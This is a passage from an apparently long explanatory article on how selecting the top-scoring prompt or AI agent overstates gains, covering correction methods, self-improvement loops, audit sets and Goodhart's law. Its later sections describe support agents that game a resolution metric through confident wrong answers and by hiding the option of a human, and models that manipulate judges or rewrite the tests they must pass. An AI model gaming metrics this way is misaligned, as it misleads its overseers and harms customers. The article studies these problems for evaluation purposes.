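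Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, using 11 open-weight models, two search programs and four search budgets. The top prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search program. SIREN's average error was between −0.2 and +0.1 points. SIREN also correctly identified whether the tuned system beat the default prompt in 167 of 176 cases, compared with 109 for the top score.

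These results make SIREN look better than it is, because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighted rule. The weights in these tests were nearly equal. A prompt with 35% accuracy got only about 5% more weight than one with 30%, so the reference was close to the average quality of the shortlist, and the best prompt should score above that even without luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both judged 165 of the 176 cases correctly. Luck had little effect on the top score because the shortlist had only six to ten prompts, all tested on the same 1,000-plus tasks.

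SIREN suits a team that wants to know how well a search procedure works, or that would deploy its prompts at random in proportion to their weights. A team that deploys only the top prompt needs a forecast for that prompt instead. SIREN's guarantees cover only the frozen shortlist, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the team ran the search again.

### Matching the method to the decision

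In May 2026, Berman and colleagues compared the main correction methods on seven measures. Three assess estimates of the winner's true value: average error, mean squared error, and how often a 95% interval contains the true value. Three more assess estimates of the best variant's true value in the same way, and the seventh is regret.

Their most relevant simulation imitates a commercial testing platform. Between two and ten variants share 5,700 visitors, about 63% of visitors convert, and 82% of variants have no effect. The methods that did best overall were:

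| What the team wants | Best method |
|---|---|
| A forecast for the winner that is right on average | Cross-fitting |
| A forecast for the winner with the smallest squared error | Shrinkage |
| An interval for the winner | Empirical likelihood |
| An estimate of the best variant's value that is right on average | Cross-fitting or shrinkage |
| An estimate of the best variant's value with the smallest squared error | Shrinkage |
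| An interval for the best variant | Empirical likelihood |
| The smallest regret | The highest uncorrected score |

Berman and colleagues propose empirical likelihood, which keeps every value that is plausible given the data and uses a different cutoff when the top variants are too close to separate. The hybrid intervals did about as well in this simulation. In tests with small samples and yes-or-no outcomes, the hybrid and sample-splitting intervals both contained the true value too rarely.

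The ranking also depends on the number of variants and how far apart they are. As the number grew towards ten, bootstrap corrections overtook shrinkage on squared error. In separate simulations with two variants, the uncorrected score was best on every target once the gap between them was large, which meant about four standard errors with 100 people in the test. That gap corresponds to 8 points in a support test with 1,000 conversations for each agent, and few changes to a working agent are that big.

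Correcting an estimate can also make a decision harder, because most corrections add variance. If a team only wants to know whether a challenger beats a well-tuned incumbent, the corrected gain may be right on average but too imprecise to settle it. Cross-fitting also leads to worse choices on average if the team uses it to choose the agent. For two agents 1.5 points apart, choosing on half the data raises the expected regret from 0.35 to 0.45 points. The company should choose on all its data, whatever method it uses for the forecast.

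In the earlier example, the top scorer used a more expensive model that was worth the extra cost only if its true lead was at least 2 points. After shrinkage, the chance of such a lead is about 13%, so the company should stay with a cheaper agent unless the possible savings would cover the cost of a large rerun.

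## Repeated selection of prompts and agents on the same tasks

The corrections above suit a team that chooses once from a fixed list of agents. An automatic loop chooses again every round, usually on the same tasks, and keeps a new candidate only if it beats the incumbent's stored score.

### A lucky incumbent

Suppose such a loop tests support agents on 16 saved conversations. The incumbent has a true resolution rate of 70%, but it was selected for resolving 13 of the 16, or 81%. Because the loop stores that score, the incumbent keeps its 11 points of luck in every later round. A candidate with a true rate of 75% has to resolve at least 14 conversations to replace it. If the candidate's results are independent of the incumbent's, it has about a 20% chance of doing so. Its chance would be 63% against an incumbent that had resolved 11 conversations, a typical result for a true rate of 70%.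 This problem, in which a lucky incumbent keeps its place against better candidates, is called lock-in.

Comparing candidates with the stored score also rejects useless ones, but not reliably. A candidate with a true rate of 70% has a 10% chance of resolving 14 or more conversations. If the loop tries 20 such candidates, at least one will probably do so, and the recorded score will rise again even though the agent is no better.

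### Reusing held-out tasks

A 5% significance test also loses its guarantee here, because it assumes that nobody used the test data to write the candidate. In a loop, the candidates in round ten are based on those that did well on the same tasks in the first nine rounds, so they depend on the luck in those tasks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls such a process adaptive. Ordinary corrections for multiple comparisons work for a list of candidates fixed before the test, but here each result affects which candidates come next.

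A bound by Dwork and colleagues shows how repeated selection on the same tasks can weaken a statistical guarantee. Suppose that all the information from earlier results used to choose the next candidate fits into $k$ bits. Then there are at most $2^k$ possible next candidates. If the test errs with probability at most $\beta$ for each of them, the chance of an error is at most $2^k\beta$. Twenty decisions to accept or reject make 20 bits, or about a million possible histories, so a 5% guarantee would require a test at the level of about 0.000005%. Real loops rarely come close to this worst case, but the bound shows why it helps to reveal less about the held-out tasks. Their algorithm Thresholdout compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the developer gets the held-out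 score with noise added.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply a similar idea to machine-learning competitions, where contestants see a score for each of their many entries. The Ladder algorithm shows a contestant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, its worst-case error is on the order of $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, while the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions therefore multiplies the Ladder's worst-case error by about 1.3 and the ordinary leaderboard's by 10.

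Such guarantees are weak for very small task sets. For 80 submissions and 16 items, the Ladder's error bound is 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, before including any constants. Reuse can still be fairly harmless in practice. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting among the entries to a Kaggle contest, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from the ordinary one.

### A model that rewrites its own instructions

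Litao Hu of Meta and Yutong Tang of Microsoft measured what happens in self-improvement loops in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (October 2026). In their loop, a small language model improves its own instruction over 20 rounds:

1. The model reads its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples that it got wrong, and writes four new instructions.
2. The program scores each of them on a selection set of $n$ items, which stays the same throughout the run.
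3. The best of the four replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. This rule is called greedy acceptance.

The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer required), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types of request) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The first instruction was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." Each instruction's true accuracy was estimated on a separate set of 600 items.

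The noise model splits a candidate's measured gain over the incumbent into three parts:

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k.$$

$\Delta_k$ is the true gain, $\eta_k$ is the candidate's own luck, and $c$ is an error common to all four candidates because they are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. On fresh items, $c$ averages zero, and the formula for a single choice gives the winner's overstatement. On reused items, the incumbent's good luck enters $c$ with a minus sign and lowers every challenger's measured gain. Because the challengers are rewrites of the incumbent, they can share some of that luck, and the net effect depends on how much they share.

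The model also shows when greedy acceptance is too lenient. If the true gains of new candidates average $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$, and the noise is independent with standard deviation $e$, the best threshold for a single decision on fresh items is a measured gain of

$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

Hu and Tang found that $\mu$ was usually negative. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. In the pilot runs for the smallest model on TREC, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the noise is 8 points, a plausible value for 16 items, the threshold is a gain of about 12 points, or two items out of 16, while greedy acceptance requires a gain of only one item.

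Using fresh data in every round would prevent lock-in, but it can make greedy acceptance more harmful. Suppose a company tests one change to its support agent each week on live traffic, with 1,000 new conversations for each version, and launches the change if the measured gain is positive. If every change makes the agent 1 point worse, about 31% will still pass. After 20 weeks the company will have launched about six changes, and the agent will be about 6 points worse even though the measured gains add up to about 8 points. Comparing each change with a stored lucky score would have blocked some of these launches. In a small exploratory comparison on TREC, with three runs per method, loops that drew new selection items every round accepted 33 changes and gained 14.4 points on held-out items, while loops that reused their items accepted 16 changes and gained 21.3 points.

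### Measured and real gains

Hu and Tang fixed the design and five hypotheses of their main study in writing before the first of its 336 runs. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 runs had finished. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool of items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They ran each acceptance rule eight times on each of four combinations of model and task, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

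The table gives the results for greedy acceptance. The gap is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Gap, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Gap, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
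| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 items, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 items they were 1 to 5 points too high. The reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where the p-value was 0.058. On Banking77, scores in the loops with 16 items rose by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy did not improve. Many teams work closer to the small end of this range, since Anthropic's guide suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks.

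A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC. On GSM8K the difference was within the noise, and on Banking77 neither size helped.

Luck inflated the incumbent's score more as the rounds went on. With 16 items, the score was too high relative to the starting instruction by 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. But each later acceptance added less luck than the first. For changes accepted in the first round, the measured gains were 9.1 points too high on average, almost exactly as the noise model predicts. For changes accepted against an incumbent that had already won a round, they were 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh items. Lock-in would produce this pattern, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

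It is unclear how many real improvements lock-in blocked. In runs that scored every candidate on the held-out items, only 1.7% of late candidates beat the incumbent on the selection set, while 16% beat it on the held-out items. Most of that 16% were better by less than 1.8 points, about one standard error, so many may not have been real improvements.

Starting from a good instruction makes the problem worse, because there is less real gain to find. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, an instruction from one of its own earlier runs. With 16 items, the average measured gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by only −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang decided to add half of these runs after seeing the first half, so the exact significance levels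 deserve less weight than those of the main study.

### Two prompt optimizers

Widely used optimization programs have the same problem. GEPA rewrites a prompt by having a language model analyze failures in small batches of examples. It adds promising prompts to a pool and returns the one that scores best on a validation set, which it reuses throughout the search. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions, then searches among them, using earlier scores to decide what to try next. Hu and Tang ran both programs with Qwen3.5-4B doing the task and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the prompts. The table shows averages over five runs.

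| Program and starting point | Task | Items | Measured gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| | | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| | Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| | | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, strong prompt | TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| | | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| | Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| | | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
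| | | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| | Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| | | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These figures apply to the validation score, which a team sees while the optimizer is running and may be tempted to quote. They do not contradict GEPA's published gains, which come from separate test sets.

GEPA's small validation sets gave very misleading scores but did not produce worse prompts. The runs that started from a one-sentence prompt all had the same budget of 1,000 scored examples. This allowed GEPA about 40 reflections on its mistakes with 16 validation items, but only three to five with 256. The extra search made up for the less accurate selection of prompts. MIPROv2 ran 24 trials with either size, so the larger set required 16 times as much scoring per trial but did not reduce the search. On TREC, the larger set doubled MIPROv2's real gain.

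*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) examines the same trade-off for up to 100 candidate prompts and 20 to 200 test items. It used two small models on three text-classification tasks and recorded which items each prompt got right, so that the selection could be simulated many times. With a fixed number of evaluations, using almost all of them to test on more items worked best on tasks near their accuracy ceiling. Trying more prompts helped on a task with room for improvement.

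The winner's score was up to 8.8 points too high with 100 prompts and 100 items. The earlier formula would give about 12.5 points if the prompts were equally good and their scores were independent and near 50%. But the prompts were very similar, and pools of 105 to 111 behaved like 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model from scratch added the least variety. A correction based on the full number of prompts overshot enough to be worse than no correction, while one based on the effective number of independent prompts did well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* describes the similarity as increasing the bias, which is hard to reconcile with that overshoot. A safer conclusion is that the raw number of prompts is a poor basis for correcting the result of an automatic search.

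### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang tested over whole runs whether three stricter rules, meant to let in less luck than greedy acceptance, produced better agents. The first was an ordinary 5% significance test on the items where the candidate and the incumbent gave different results. The second, select-then-confirm, picked the best candidate on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used a pilot run to estimate how good new candidates usually are, shrank each measured gain accordingly, and accepted the best candidate if its corrected gain was positive.

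None of them beat greedy acceptance. With 16 items, the shrinkage rule ended 2.1 points below it on held-out accuracy (p = 0.06), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below (p = 0.19). The 5% test lost 7.4 points on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it also rejected most of the real improvements.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about strict rules. It uses the betting test described earlier, with a 5% limit on false acceptances and half the gambler's money staked each time. A candidate therefore needs at least eight more wins than losses. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, 40 reused items to make the decisions and 120 others to check them.

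In one experiment, Shawn planted a harmful sentence in the prompt, so that removing it was a large and known improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve results on the check items. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful sentence. In the other experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's wording was partly random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were useless or harmful. PACE averaged fewer than one change per run.

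The two studies disagree mainly because they differ in the gains available to the loops and in how they judge the results. Shawn's loops had either one very large gain to find, which almost any test would detect, or no large gain, in which case the best policy was to change nothing. On TREC, several moderate gains were available, and a strict test on 16 items misses most of those. Shawn also emphasizes how many accepted changes were false, while Hu and Tang emphasize the final held-out accuracy. A useless change counts as an error on the first measure but doesn't lower the second.

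Shawn's own results on final accuracy are closer to Hu and Tang's. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points after the planted sentence was gone. When Shawn planted a milder sentence, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. PACE did better with the 3-billion-parameter model, at 74 points against 54 for greedy acceptance, but the greedy runs varied so much that five are too few to establish a difference. Greedy acceptance clearly harmed only the weakest model, which lost 4.9 points.

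Hu and Tang tested PACE only on single decisions with fresh items, so the pre-registered runs do not show how it would perform over a whole run. With 16 items, a greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while PACE raised it by 0.02, mostly because it accepted almost nothing. With 128 items, greedy acceptance raised accuracy by 0.50 points and PACE by 0.43.

Shawn states that PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run. Twenty useless candidates could therefore produce one false acceptance on average, even if the limit held perfectly. The limit also holds only if the candidate does not depend on chance variation in the items, which is doubtful when items are reused. A strict rule is still sensible if each change is hard to maintain or could break something. If missing an improvement does more harm than accepting a useless change, a larger selection set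 is a better use of the team's effort.

### From prompts to full agents

Hu and Tang's loops change only an instruction. Their tasks have fixed right answers and involve no tools or code, and the largest model they used has 27 billion parameters. A full agent's randomness would add noise, which would make the winner's curse larger if the true differences between candidates stayed the same.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested a loop that rewrites an agent's harness, including its prompts, tools and memory. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When they ran the search and measured the results on the same tasks, the average success rate rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. When the loop instead searched on 45 tasks and used ten others to choose a harness, the average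 on the remaining 34 was 63.2% both before and after the search.

Wang and colleagues interpret this difference as severe overfitting, but it is only about 2 points, and 34 tasks are too few to rule out a true gain of that size. Their comparison with repeated attempts is more informative. When the tasks' tests were unavailable, letting the original agent try five times and pick what it judged the best answer raised its average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while the rewritten harness scored 67.4%. A team may therefore gain more by using the same amount of compute for extra attempts than for a search for a better harness.

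The results were much better on games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules for itself, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its harness as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. Each harness served a single game, so these gains do not show that the harness would work elsewhere. Fitting a harness to one game is fine if the goal is to do well at that game, but a support agent has to handle new customers, so its team needs gains on new tasks.

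Other studies suggest that such gains exist but are uneven. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), agents built up their own notes and tools from experience while their models stayed fixed. Some frontier agents made large and lasting gains on held-out tasks, while others changed little. The gains often carried over only partly to less familiar environments. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 built harnesses with higher overall and validation scores when their search time rose from 24 to 48 hours. The higher validation scores are weak evidence of real improvement, because luck alone would also raise them with more search.

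Even a real gain does not mean that the agent has become better at improving itself. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalyzed runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents edit their own code. It measured each agent's quality on half of the tasks and the effect of its next edit on the other half, so that regression to the mean could not distort the result. Better agents' edits were no more useful, and the average effect of an edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. Self-editing did produce working agents more often, in 49% of edits compared with 33% when the original agent made all the edits.

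### Luck without a choice

Early luck can also persist in a loop that never compares scores. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied web-browsing agents that write down lessons after each task and consult them later, without testing whether the lessons improve the score. The agents used GPT-5-mini, and each experiment ran three times.

When the website failed to load on the map tasks, the agent estimated distances with a formula for the shortest path on a sphere. This sometimes gave the right answer, so the agent saved the method to its memory. The earlier it saved the method, the more often it used it afterwards. Across the experiments, adding memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases, although three runs give only a rough measure of variation. On one group of tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs widened from 4.4 to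 7.8 points. A team that starts several such loops and keeps the best one is therefore choosing partly on luck, even if nothing inside the loop selects on scores.

The order of the tasks also mattered. In the WebArena benchmark's usual order, where easy tasks tend to come first, one memory method raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which was within the noise. When the tasks were shuffled, it lowered the rate by 4.5 points. Better information about what each task required and what had gone wrong recovered about a third of the loss. Tasks from live customers do not arrive in order of difficulty, so the shuffled result is probably the better guide to production.

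In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show how large an apparent improvement can be when nothing has changed. They studied a model that trains on its own answers and ran the same tests on an untrained copy as a control. A common measure counts problems that the model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. By this measure, the untrained copy of Qwen3-8B "gained" seven of 25 previously unsolved problems, each through a single lucky answer.

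A stricter limit of two correct answers removed all seven, but partly by luck. In 110 comparisons between tests of the untrained model, about 6% of the unsolved problems still passed it. Xu, Yan and colleagues therefore pooled 11 tests of the untrained model into one baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem. Against this baseline, training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 hardest problems, while the three kinds of self-training improved results on none, one or two.

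These experiments compare a model before and after training and do not pick the best of many candidates, so the errors are not a winner's curse. A loop can have both problems. An easy way to check for the winner's curse is to enter an unchanged copy of the incumbent as a candidate from time to time. If the copy often "wins", the loop is reacting to noise.

### Audit sets

The simplest protection against a misleading score is an audit set, which contains tasks that the loop never uses for selection. The team scores only the starting agent and the final agent on it. Hu and Tang tried this with 64 items. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget of a loop with 16 selection items. In those loops, the measured gain was 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points.

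That is still a large error, since the average true gain in these runs was only 6.2 points. Doubling the audit set to 128 items reduced the error to 4.4 points. A team that wants to detect gains of a few points needs several hundred items. Shrinkage based on the loop's own scores needed no extra evaluations and also removed most of the average bias, but its typical error was 10.7 points. It corrected too much on TREC, where the first gains were real, and too little on the other tasks, because it did not account for the luck that had built up in the incumbent's score.

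An audit set, like any held-out data, becomes another selection set if the team restarts the loop until the result looks good. The same is true of the unused tasks in SIREN, the resampling method described earlier. A company with live traffic can refill its audit set with recent conversations, which also lets it check whether the agent still works for its current customers. But new conversations do not correct a faulty grader. If the search has found answers that the grader wrongly accepts, those answers will score well on the audit set too.

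## When choosing the highest score favours gaming

A flaw in the metric can also determine which agent wins. Suppose one of the 20 support agents sounds confident even when its answer is doubtful, and never mentions that customers can ask for a person. More of its customers leave without complaining, and Intercom's rule counts those conversations as "assumed resolved". The agent scores higher without solving more problems. A team that keeps choosing the highest scorer may end up with more and more agents like this one.

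### The argument and the objections to it

The argument has three premises:

1. Variants differ in how far they raise the score without serving the goal.
2. These differences persist in use, and new variants copy them from the winner.
3. The team selects on the score alone.

If all three hold, selection raises gaming along with any real improvement it finds.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why variants should differ in this way. A score combines many qualities into one number, so very different behaviors can get the same score, such as a valid proof and an invented argument that resembles one. The survey sorts exploits into four levels. The simplest exaggerate surface features that graders reward, such as length or flattery. Others take shortcuts in the work itself, for example by guessing an answer and making up the reasoning.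 More capable systems may manipulate the judge, or change the environment by rewriting the tests they have to pass.

Gaming affects the choice only if the candidates differ in how much they do it. If all 20 agents flatter customers equally, flattery raises every score by the same amount and doesn't change the winner. Some metrics are also hard to game, such as whether a replacement card was delivered. But checkable outcomes are not a complete defense, because a checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess, as Wang, Tian and colleagues point out.

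New variants can inherit gaming because engineers usually create them by editing the winner's prompt. A sentence that discourages transfers to staff then survives until an edit removes it. The survey also describes evidence that models trained on flawed scores carry their shortcuts over to other tasks, but this is less relevant to a team that edits prompts without training the model. Gaming may fade over time. Customers who get wrong answers come back, and some learn to ask for a person at once. A trick may also stop working when the team changes models. But a test as short as T-Tech's nine-day trial could easily end before customers adapt.

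The premise that teams select on the score alone is the one least likely to hold for a careful team. T-Tech, for example, also counted repeat contacts and had experts look for errors. The premise is much closer to the truth for automatic loops, which often have no other information to use. Extra measures help only if they detect the kind of gaming that occurs and the team acts on them. OpenAI launched its flattering update even though its testers had doubts about it.

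This can happen without anyone gaming the metric on purpose, though strategic competitors may do that too. The argument does not establish how much gaming rises or whether the real improvement is worth the increase.

### Splitting the winner's lead

To put numbers on the argument, write each variant's score as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{goal value} + \text{gaming} + \text{noise}.$$

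In the support example, goal value is the percentage of conversations in which the agent solves the problem. Gaming is the percentage that count as resolved even though the problem remains. Their sum is the true value on the metric. Suppose the three parts are independent and normally distributed across variants, with variances $\sigma_v^2$, $\sigma_g^2$ and $e^2$.

The earlier calculation for luck now applies to each part separately. A part's share of the winner's expected lead equals its share of the variance in the scores. For gaming, this gives

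$$\text{gaming lead} = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_g^2+e^2}\times k(K)\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_g^2+e^2},$$

where $k(K)$ is the same constant as before, 1.87 for 20 variants. The table uses a variance of 1 for both goal value and gaming. The noise variance is 2.1 with 1,000 conversations per agent and 0.21 with 10,000. All leads are in percentage points over the average variant.

| Part of the winner's lead | 1,000 conversations each | 10,000 conversations each |
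|---|---|---|
| Goal value | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| Gaming | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| Noise | 1.94 | 0.26 |
| Total measured lead | 3.78 | 2.78 |

Ten times the data removes most of the luck, but the chosen agent now games the metric by over a third more. It also solves more problems, by the same proportion, so the extra traffic is still worth having in this example. However, gaming becomes riskier because the team will trust the result more. The agent's measured lead now holds up almost completely in a retest, even though less than half of that lead comes from solving problems.

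The team cannot detect gaming by collecting a fresh sample of the same metric. With 1,000 conversations per variant, the winner's lead would fall from 3.78 to about 1.84 points in a retest, and the team would correctly attribute the drop to luck. But half of the remaining lead would still come from gaming. Shrinkage would also predict a lead of 1.84 points, which is correct for the resolution rate but twice the real gain in solved problems. To separate gaming from real improvement, the team has to measure solved problems directly for at least some of the variants.

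A second metric with different weaknesses would also help. If the team ranks its agents on the average of two metrics that both track solved problems but reward unrelated kinds of gaming, the gaming variance halves. If the noise stays the same, the winner's gaming lead falls from 0.92 to 0.49 points, and its lead in goal value rises slightly to 0.98.

Repeated selection increases gaming much faster than adding candidates to a single round does. Suppose the team runs five rounds, each with fresh conversations and 20 new variants. The variants are on average as good as the last winner and vary as much as before. Luck does not carry over between rounds, but goal value and gaming each rise by 4.6 points over the five rounds. The resolution rate goes from 70% to about 79%, but only half of that increase is real improvement. A single round would need roughly $10^{20}$ candidates to produce as much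 gaming. Actual loops improve more slowly, because most rewrites make an agent worse and good ideas run out.

### When selection makes the agent worse

So far gaming has only exaggerated the gain. It can also do damage, for instance if customers act on a confident wrong answer. Suppose each point of gaming costs $c$ points of goal value in ways that the metric doesn't register. The winner's net lead in goal value is then

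$$\frac{\sigma_v^2 - c\,\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_g^2+e^2}}\times k(K).$$

Selection does harm once $c$ exceeds $\sigma_v^2/\sigma_g^2$, the ratio of the value variance to the gaming variance, which is 1 in the example. If $c$ is 1.5 and each variant has 1,000 conversations, the winner is 0.46 points worse than the average variant. With 10,000 conversations each, it is 0.63 points worse. Adding more candidates also increases the harm.

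The ratio may well fall as an agent matures, if engineers run out of real improvements while the ways to game the metric remain. If the standard deviation of goal value halves to 0.5 points, selection does harm at any $c$ above 0.25.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a more general formula in which the metric's error may depend on the goal. If $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $q$ their covariance, the goal's share of a very high score is

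$$\frac{a+q}{a+b+2q}.$$

The threshold for $c$ is the same if the harm from gaming is counted as part of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the metric's error, which makes the share always positive. Selection can therefore do harm in this model only if the error varies more than the goal.

The numerator $a+q$ is also the covariance between the metric and the goal. So if everything is normally distributed, selection helps whenever higher-scoring variants tend to be better. A team can check this by having experts judge all 20 agents, including the low scorers, although 20 agents give only a rough estimate of the correlation. The check is less reassuring if the relationship between the metric and the goal changes at high scores.

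### Which kinds of Goodhart's law are noise

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The table adds an example of each for a support agent.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example | Noise or gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores tend to contain large errors in the variant's favor | An agent gets easy customers by chance, or its tone happens to discourage complaints | Either |
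| Extremal | The metric follows the goal in the usual range but not at extreme scores | Fewer transfers usually go with better answers, but an agent that never transfers anyone leaves hard cases unsolved | Gaming |
| Causal | Someone raises the metric in a way that bypasses the goal | The team makes the agent close conversations after a minute of silence | Gaming |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the metric | A vendor paid per resolution tunes its agent to the counting rule | Gaming |

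The regressional kind of Goodhart's law causes the confusion. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as a score equal to the goal plus a normally distributed error, and consider it unavoidable for any inexact metric. The error is noise if it changes when the same agent runs again, and gaming if it stays the same. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* applies the term to pure luck, as when a greedy loop keeps accepting harmful changes on fresh data.

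*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat and recommends Bayesian estimation. This is good advice for correcting for luck, because the team can work out the noise variance from the number of conversations. To correct for gaming, the team would also need to know how much gaming differs between variants, which they can't learn from the metric alone.

Regressional and extremal effects can arise just from selecting among existing variants. In the extremal case, the relationship between metric and goal changes, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. Causal effects arise only when someone intervenes. For example, if a company plans many windmills from past wind measurements, the windmills themselves may slow the wind. Automatic loops are open to both kinds of problem because they choose among versions of the agent and also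 rewrite it.

### Rare exploits and heavy tails

Under a normal distribution, very large exploits almost never occur. Suppose instead that 99% of variants do not game the metric and 1% have an exploit worth 10 points. The gaming variance is still about 1. With 20 candidates, there is an 18% chance that at least one has the exploit, and a variant that has it nearly always wins. The winner's expected lead in goal value is 0.87 points, almost the same as the 0.92 in the normal case.

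With 100 candidates, the chance rises to 63%, and the lead in goal value falls to 0.62 points instead of rising to 1.24 as it would in the normal case. Testing more variants makes the chosen agent worse here, because a candidate with an exploit this large wins almost regardless of how many problems it solves.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, as the score required for selection rises, the average value of the selected options can eventually fall back to that of unselected ones. This happens when the error in the score is independent of value and has a much heavier tail than value does. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme outcomes become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. Under these conditions, an enormous score is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from a large error and a large value together. If the error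 has a sufficiently thin tail, as a normal error does, and value has no upper limit, the average value keeps rising.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between the metric and the goal among the top scorers. If the errors are normally distributed, this correlation fades extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, and the goal has an upper limit, the correlation can become negative. They suggest that selecting fewer than the top 50% may already be counterproductive when the overall correlation is 0.9, or fewer than the top 14% when it is 0.99. These limits depend on the distributions, and when the goal also followed a power law, one of their examples showed harm only beyond about the top one in four million.

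El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation program whose metric underestimated how strongly recommendations shape users' tastes. Across 100,000 versions, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest metric score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They present this as a sign of what feedback between a program and its users could do, and don't consider it strong evidence about real systems.

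For agents, heavy tails are mainly a concern for errors from gaming, because averaging over many conversations makes errors from luck roughly normal. A resolution rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits its errors, but the 10-point exploit shows that a limited error can still cause much of the harm. Metrics with no upper limit, such as messages per user, allow more extreme errors.

Direct measurements are scarce. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences between answers. Scores for ordinary text written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. For one of the two models, the distribution of scores for random text was harder to classify.

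Choosing the highest score can fail even when the metric's errors have thin tails, if those errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the metric is right on average at every level of quality, but its errors are large for ordinary options and zero for very good or very bad ones. Almost all of the highest scores then go to ordinary options.

### Picking the best of many answers

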